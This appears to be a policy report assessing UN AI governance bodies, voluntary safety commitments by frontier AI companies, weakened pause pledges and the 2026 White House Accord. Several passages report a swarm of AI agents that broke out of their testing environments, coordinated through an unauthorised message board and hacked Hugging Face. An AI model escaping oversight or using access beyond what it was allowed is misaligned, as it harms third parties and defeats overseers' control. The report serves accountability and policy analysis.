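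After an open call, the Secretary-General picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States, China and Germany have two each. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The resolution bars UN employees but not employees of AI companies, so the panel's independence depends heavily on those disclosures.

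In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although the United States had let the resolution that created the panel pass without a vote six months earlier.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late. It reports that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. It estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Most other countries therefore depend on systems they can't build, inspect or audit. The panel counts dozens of governance instruments meant to embed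 ethics and human rights in AI, and finds that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness".

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel has been less cautious about describing dangers, and in September it published a brief on AI agents, which are systems that act on their own to reach a goal. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts the brief's main case, in which a swarm of agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

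Some of this work would have existed without the compact. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit in Britain. Participants in a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the two reports cover many of the same risks. The panel's main additions are Assembly-appointed members from every region and a duty to present its findings to governments each year.

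The resolution provides no new money for the panel. The Secretary-General has to find staff support within existing resources. Governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, so an AI company could help pay for a panel that assesses its products, but all contributions must be public.

### The first Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for at most two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs write a summary, which governments do not negotiate line by line. The co-chairs of the first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

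The organisers spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

Published attendance figures differ widely. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries, about 84 percent of the UN's membership. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, while the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200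 from over 100. Some of the higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend, or who came for the other UN technology meetings that week.

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office (ODET), lists four areas where they saw "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds great promise for development but has wide-ranging implications, so countries have to weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment. The third is that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

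Most governments could accept all of this without changing their policies. None of the four areas includes a target, a date, a rule for companies or a danger that companies should test for. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the Dialogue's main strength is the legitimacy it gains by including every country, but that including every country also makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

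The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task because its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that these will feed into a review of the whole compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session.

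### The missing money

In the compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building that took into account an earlier UN advisory body's proposal for a Global Fund on AI. António Guterres sent the Assembly his options in 2025, and at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 he called for a $3 billion fund. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026) summarises his speech there, in which he said that a few wealthy countries or billionaires must not decide AI's future alone.

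Five months later, participants at a meeting in Geneva still listed the financing gap among their main concerns, according to the Global Network Initiative. The co-chairs included "sustained investment" in their four areas of agreement but named no amount or donor. The UN did open its AI Resource Hub during the Dialogue, but the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (2026) notes that the UN's AI work remains scattered across many bodies.

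Reforms under the Global Compact on Refugees often came where the World Bank provided funding, and developing countries that want AI capacity don't yet seem to have a similar source of money from the UN.

### Who wants a UN role

The US government is the most openly opposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI". In September 2026 he told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States still took part in the Geneva Dialogue, where a White House adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. It puts more effort into groups it leads. In June, 34 other countries joined it in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

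China supports a larger international role but is also building its own institution. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. China also supported a joint statement with the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, at the Dialogue. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the United States and China took opposite positions in the Security Council but have also made a narrow deal on AI incidents. They evidently don't need the UN to negotiate with each other.

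In Geneva, the EU asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all grounded AI governance in international human rights law in their statements. But the EU had just postponed the high-risk obligations in its own AI Act by 16 months.

Developing countries mostly want access to AI and the means to develop and govern it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the statements made in Geneva and finds no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the one from the Group of 77 and China. It argues that access to AI is the theme on which the UN could most plausibly produce real commitments. That seems right, because access fits the UN's development work and almost every government says it wants more access. But access is a different goal from making the most capable models safer, which depends mainly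 on a few companies in the United States and China.

Even so, interest in safety has grown at the UN. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's 2026 general debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI spreads knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

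### Civil society's assessment

Campaign groups welcomed the Dialogue but wanted much more from it. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five coalitions wrote, says that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that groups had few chances to speak directly with governments. The coalitions asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on some uses of AI, such as biometric mass surveillance and systems that meaningfully enhance chemical or biological threats. They also wanted human rights due diligence and a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for AI development. The co-chairs' four areas of agreement include human rights but not these specific demands.

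The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, sees "significant structural hurdles" to putting the compact's human rights promises into practice, and reports that groups including the World Wide Web Foundation have objected to the compact's design. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, were more positive about resolution 79/325, which they called a timely and substantive step when international agreement was hard to reach. Both assessments can be correct, since it was difficult for governments to agree on the two bodies, but they gave them very little authority.

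### The New Delhi declaration

Governments have also made promises about AI at a series of summits outside the UN. The fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, ended with a declaration by 86 countries, including the United States and China. According to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), the declaration contained no concrete commitment to regulate AI. The signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and said, on safety, that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

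The United States had refused to sign the previous year's declaration in Paris. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the US signature in New Delhi as evidence that the text was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more generous, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential". Kak's inference is persuasive here because Kratsios rejected global governance of AI the day before his government signed. Downs and colleagues would probably share her view.

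The Global Digital Compact is somewhat stronger because its signatories made promises that outsiders could check, though most were about meetings and reports. By 2026 anyone could see whether the panel existed and whether the Dialogue had met. The New Delhi declaration contains much less that outsiders can check, but the US signed it in the same month that it voted against the panel's members.

### Why the conduct promises are hard to judge

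Creating a UN body is an easy promise for governments to keep. They control the General Assembly, so they don't need cooperation from companies, and the cost is low. Keeping that promise counts as compliance and, to some extent, effectiveness, because a forum on AI governance open to every state probably would not have started in 2026 without the compact. But creating the body is little evidence of whether anyone will build or use AI differently.

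There is no baseline for measuring changes in conduct. In the Global Digital Compact, governments committed to pursue "meaningful and measurable actions", but they chose no indicators for human oversight or transparency of AI. The migration compact also began without indicators.

Even a clear numerical target would only partly show whether the compact has had an effect. The objective on internet access has one, and by July 2026 the ITU's count of people offline had fallen to 2.2 billion. But internet use was already spreading before the compact was adopted in 2024, so the compact may have contributed little to the fall. It would be even harder to attribute a change in AI companies' behaviour to the compact, because national laws, customers and the companies' own promises also affect what they do.

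The panel could help with measurement. Besides reports on the environment and child safety, it plans a brief on how effective AI governance instruments are. It also has some of the independence that Farahat and Bast look for in an assessor, but its mandate is to assess the technology and its effects and doesn't include judging individual governments or companies. The Secretary-General must write a progress report for the 2027 review, which would be the first official account of the whole compact's results. Unless governments agree on indicators before then, the report's section on AI will have to rely mostly on the activities of the new bodies.

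## Voluntary safety commitments by frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies have made their main safety promises outside the UN, mostly at a government's invitation. Until 2026, none of these promises included outside checks on whether companies kept them.

| Promise | Date | Companies | What they promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Eight commitments on testing, security and openness | None |
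| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework; hold back models whose risks they cannot control | February 2025 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, outside auditors and board review | December 2026 and January 2027 |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangers (red-teaming), to share what they learned about risks, and to protect their model weights, the trained parameters a thief could use to run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated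 audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that trailed the leaders had promised nothing about its own models. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's existing best one. Neither version explained how a company should show that it had kept a promise, and the White House set up no monitoring.

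Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two scorers separately judged each of the 480 company-question pairs and agreed on about three quarters of them. They settled the rest with their co-authors and blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

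The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13 percent. Scores on individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Companies that met it, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
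| State what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk on the White House list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies mostly kept the promises that took little effort or helped sales. Developers describe what their models can do to attract customers, whether or not they have promised to. Joining a forum was also easy, since every company qualified through its membership of a US government consortium. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether companies shared information about risks there.

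The commitment to mark AI-generated content had the highest average, 92 percent, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84 percent, which was still better than the result for any other commitment. Security of model weights was worst. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent in one place, but 17 fits its company scores.)

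These scores cover only compliance that companies have made public, so a zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of it. The companies had promised public reports under just one of the eight commitments, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to disclose its methods. Other scores were generous. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

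The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it did not score companies that never signed or the signatories' conduct before July 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The Forum's guidance may have helped its members, but they also include the richest developers, which can afford large safety teams. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to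 reveal what they would have done anyway.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the main American developers and firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below those thresholds. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

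One threshold in Anthropic's framework, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tests new models for this ability, and if a model has it, the company must strengthen its safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Under the versions in force until early 2026, Anthropic had to hold the model back until those safeguards were ready.

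The Seoul promise was easier to check than the White House ones because it committed companies to publish a safety framework by a set date. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, showed 12 published frameworks in March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise cannot have caused those. Most of the other nine appeared around the Paris deadline, which suggests that the promise led some companies to write one. Banks that joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance likewise set targets when its deadlines fell due.

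Progress stopped after the Paris deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted 12 frameworks in December. When the earlier list was compiled, six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a full framework. No company is known to have faced a penalty for missing the deadline, whereas the UN Global Compact for business delists companies that don't report.

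Compliance is lower still when judged by what the frameworks contain. By METR's count, only eight of the 12 include conditions for halting a model's development, although every signatory had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not control. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI lack such conditions. Eight of the 20 companies, or 40 percent, had therefore put the most demanding part of the Seoul text into their own policies.

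The 12 frameworks also scored poorly in December 2025, when researchers graded them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

The low scores are partly due to the industry being new, whereas aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their risk management. But a company that copied the best existing practice from each of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. The frameworks are also often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its promise. When a framework is that vague, outsiders would learn little even from a perfect compliance record.

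### How the pause pledges weakened

A pledge to pause is the part of a safety framework that could cost a company the most. In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Meta stated in its framework that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". Neither company made its commitment conditional on what other companies did.

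According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

| Company | Earlier pledge | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: continue developing a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "high" or lower | 2025: a model that reaches the top level, "critical", needs safeguards during development; OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
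| Anthropic | 2023: do not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | 2026: delay development if Anthropic leads the field and its leaders consider the risk of catastrophe significant |

OpenAI's later version contains a competitor-contingent clause, which frees a company from a promise if its rivals do not keep a similar one. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has changed the level of risk, announce that it is relaxing them, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the danger. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the rival's. The exception is fairly narrow on paper, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

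Anthropic made the larger change in version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping model training while its competitors continued. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

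The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index called the changes a "moving goalpost" and argued that they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The complaint is persuasive because a pledge to pause restricts nothing while models are far from the threshold. The companies made their pledges when the dangers were mostly hypothetical and revised them as their models became more capable. Downs and colleagues would have predicted this, since the pledges lasted only while they were easy to keep. Competition was no surprise either, since Anthropic already had several well-funded rivals in 2023.

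In the companies' defense, they could reasonably hope in 2023 that governments would soon impose the same rules on everyone. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and the US government has still not passed such a law. Whether a pause by one company would make anyone safer also depends on the size of its lead. A company two years ahead of its rivals could use a pause to improve its safeguards, but one two months ahead would mostly give up its place. Anthropic's new wording reflects this by making a delay depend on being the leader. That condition also makes the pledge much harder to enforce, since every company can plausibly claim that a rival is close behind.

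Clauses that make a company's safety commitments depend on its competitors' conduct are easy to invoke and hard for outsiders to dispute, because that conduct is hard to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept to SALT II on condition that the other did, and each could check by counting the other's missile launchers by satellite. An AI company can see that a rival has released a model, but it usually cannot see how the rival tested it or what the rival is training now.

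Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said in 2026 that they would support some kind of slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each offer depends on several large developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on the same verifiable terms. No company has offered to stop first. The proposals also do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

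Promises about releasing models seem to have lasted better than promises about developing them. Companies have held back or restricted some models they judged too dangerous for general release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a television interview that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports both events. But this was two months after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and one day before a White House meeting on AI safety, so the company had strong reasons to be cautious that had nothing to do with its framework.

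### The grades of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers looked at 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. "Existential safety" in the table covers companies' plans for keeping control of highly capable systems.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
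|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The grades should be discounted somewhat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes several prominent researchers who share its concerns. Reviewers who think current methods can't control future systems will naturally give low marks for existential safety. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls.

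Companies may also have lost marks for not answering the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, and three of the four failed. But the order at the top is close to the one Wang and colleagues found using different questions and earlier evidence, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the first three places. Both assessments reward companies that publish a lot, so this agreement shows more about openness than about safety.

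The index's specific findings are more useful than its letter grades because companies can respond to them. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not determine which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure that links a breached threshold to a decision about release. The frameworks also sometimes lack measurable thresholds and truly independent audits. A company with these gaps could defeat the purpose of its framework without violating its text.

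### From promise to legal duty

California has done the most to turn safety frameworks into law. Its Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. France similarly turned the due diligence procedure in the UN Guiding Principles into a statute. California's law applies to every large frontier developer, whether or not it has signed a voluntary commitment.

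The law leaves the content largely to the company, though. A developer sets its own thresholds and can revise its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, so it can legally drop a pause pledge as long as it does so openly. SB 53 may even encourage vaguer promises, because a company now risks a penalty for breaking a strict promise in its published framework. Anthropic rewrote its pledge less than two months after the law took effect. It gave other reasons, and nothing shows that the law prompted the change, but other companies' lawyers will face the same incentive. Cofone (2026) argues more broadly in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers rather than regulators increasingly set the standards against which their own systems are measured.

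The EU's approach gives companies less freedom over the content of their commitments. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and signing the code lets a developer show that it meets the Act's requirements. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has to satisfy the Act by other means. The code, as quoted in METR's 2025 report, requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. A framework with purely descriptive thresholds, a common weakness in the index's findings, might not pass. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

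These approaching deadlines seem to have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated longer, more detailed frameworks as the American and European compliance dates drew near. Four of those companies also weakened their pause pledges, the most demanding promise in the frameworks. Both changes are roughly what one would expect if lawyers had started to review the frameworks closely.

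US federal policy has remained voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models for up to 30 days of government testing before trusted partners get access, and it explicitly rules out any mandatory licence. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* calls the order a textbook example of soft law and warns that if such measures become permanent, they will lead to years of voluntary commitments without enforceable accountability. The government can be much firmer under existing laws. Also in June, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security under export-control rules, and this had a more immediate effect than any company's own pledge has had.

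Lawsuits are another route because consumer-protection law penalizes businesses that mislead the public. Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. Their evidence includes company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

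The suit therefore relies more on what the companies have said about the danger than on promises they have broken. That makes it ambitious, because the plaintiffs are asking a judge to stop an industry under a general statute. A narrower suit might claim that a company advertised a safeguard it no longer used, but companies that announced their changes would have a good defence, since they could say they had misled nobody.

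OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law. They also cite SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, to argue that the company can't excuse the breach by saying its agents acted on their own. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but plaintiffs can use it to support claims under other laws, much as Milieudefensie used the UN Guiding Principles against Shell. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products.

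### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that some accounts call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to put internal controls on their models, to have an internal team and an independent external auditor examine those controls, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The controls must monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways. The last requirement looks like a response to the Hugging Face hack.

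One of the signatories wrote the first draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began working on the idea during a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he circulated the draft before the signing and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Both had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and scored well above the average on them. SpaceX's AI business, by contrast, had received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute two months earlier.

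Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and on the day of the signing it had no dates. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. The text allows for later legislation, stating that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps". But Trump had said earlier the same day that the government would not support guardrails on AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

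Outside opinion of the accord was divided. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will work only with binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

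The dates came on 3 December, after members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
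| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

These deadlines make the accord more precise than the 2023 commitments, and outsiders should be able to check several of them within weeks. But a company can meet almost all of them by setting up a team, signing a contract or writing a document, just as governments met their easiest promises under the Global Digital Compact by creating two UN bodies. The wording on the board meeting is weaker still. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim to" hold it.

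The companies write the minimum standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. No step in the accord commits a company to hold back a model if an auditor finds that its controls have failed. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so the company decides how to respond to a bad report.

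## Which mechanisms worked, and whether they carry over to frontier AI

The White House Accord is the first promise by AI companies to combine deadlines with outside auditors, but other voluntary schemes have had both and still changed little. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | What it asked | Who checked | What a defector lost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN moratorium on driftnet fishing | End large-scale driftnetting on the high seas by the end of 1992 | Observers, patrols and campaigners | Potentially, fish sales to the United States | The North Pacific fleets stopped on time; Italian boats carried on for years |
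| UN Global Compact (for business) | Follow ten principles and report every year | The office checked that reports arrived, but not whether they were true | Membership, for failing to report | More reports, policies and replies to critics; no general fall in harm at listed companies |
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | Look for and remedy harm to people | Nobody, until parliaments passed laws | Nothing under the text; fines or damages under some national laws | Laws in France, Germany and the EU; better procedures, little evidence of less harm |
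| Global Compact for Migration | Pursue 23 objectives | Governments reviewed themselves | Nothing | National reviews, a few plans, pledges by cities |
| Global Compact on Refugees | Share the cost and work of protecting refugees | Pledgers reported on themselves to UNHCR | Nothing under the compact | Legal reforms in host countries, often with World Bank money; resettlement collapsed |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Set targets and align lending with net zero | Members, with outside checks of their targets due within four years | Some reputation with investors | Targets, but no measurable change in lending |
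| Global Digital Compact | Set up two AI bodies and encourage safer AI | Nobody measured conduct | Nothing | Two bodies at work |
| Frontier AI companies' commitments | Test models, publish safety frameworks, hold back dangerous models | Outside researchers, using published documents | Little beyond bad publicity, until laws in California and the EU took hold | Twelve frameworks; weaker pause pledges |

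In most of the successes, an outsider controlled something the participants wanted. The US government had this leverage over the driftnet fleets, and the World Bank had it over the governments hosting refugees. The main exception is the privately owned members of the UN Global Compact for business, whose harmful incidents fell without any such outsider. Precise wording did not separate the successes from the failures. The banks had specific duties with deadlines but lent as before, while several host countries changed their laws under a refugee compact with vague objectives.

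### The wider record

Most schemes of this kind have neither monitors nor penalties. *Transnational public-private governance initiatives in world politics* (2019) introduced Westerwinter's data set of institutions in which governments or international organisations work with business and civil society on cross-border problems. Thrall, citing Westerwinter, reports that 13 percent of such initiatives have a standing capacity to monitor their members and 8 percent can enforce their rules. The UN Global Compact for business is therefore typical, and the driftnet moratorium, whose penalties came from American law, is unusual.

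Making a treaty legally binding does not seem to make up for a lack of penalties. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises their 2022 review, with co-authors, of 224 quantitative studies. Only treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their aims. Among treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not help.

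These are correlations, and the reasoning of Downs and colleagues suggests a selection effect, since governments accept penalties more readily in treaties they already expect to keep. The review also gives the norms theory some support. Treaties had larger effects when researchers measured from the date of signing than from ratification or entry into force, so governments may have changed course while negotiating, before the text bound them. Or they may have signed when they were about to change policy for their own reasons.

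The World Health Organization's non-binding code on recruiting health workers from abroad did no better than most treaties. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* found that most key informants in four high-income countries saw no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code, either eleven months or four years after its adoption. It explains this with three conditions that Hoffman and a colleague had derived for health treaties: incentives that suit the participants, institutions that promote compliance or penalise departures, and well-resourced groups that press for action. The driftnet ban eventually met all three, largely because of the United States. The migration compact has the support of campaigners and cities but lacks the incentives and institutions.

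### What is different about frontier AI

Few companies build the most capable models, so monitoring all of them takes little effort and it is easy to notice when one has not signed. But these companies compete hard, and one that stops alone quickly falls behind. Outsiders cannot see most of the conduct that matters, such as what a company trains and how it tests the result. Researchers have not agreed on tests that show when a model is dangerous, whereas an inspector could identify an illegal fishing net by measuring it.

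The governments that could impose penalties also want the technology. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the White House's terms on the day of the Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Reports and pledge trackers

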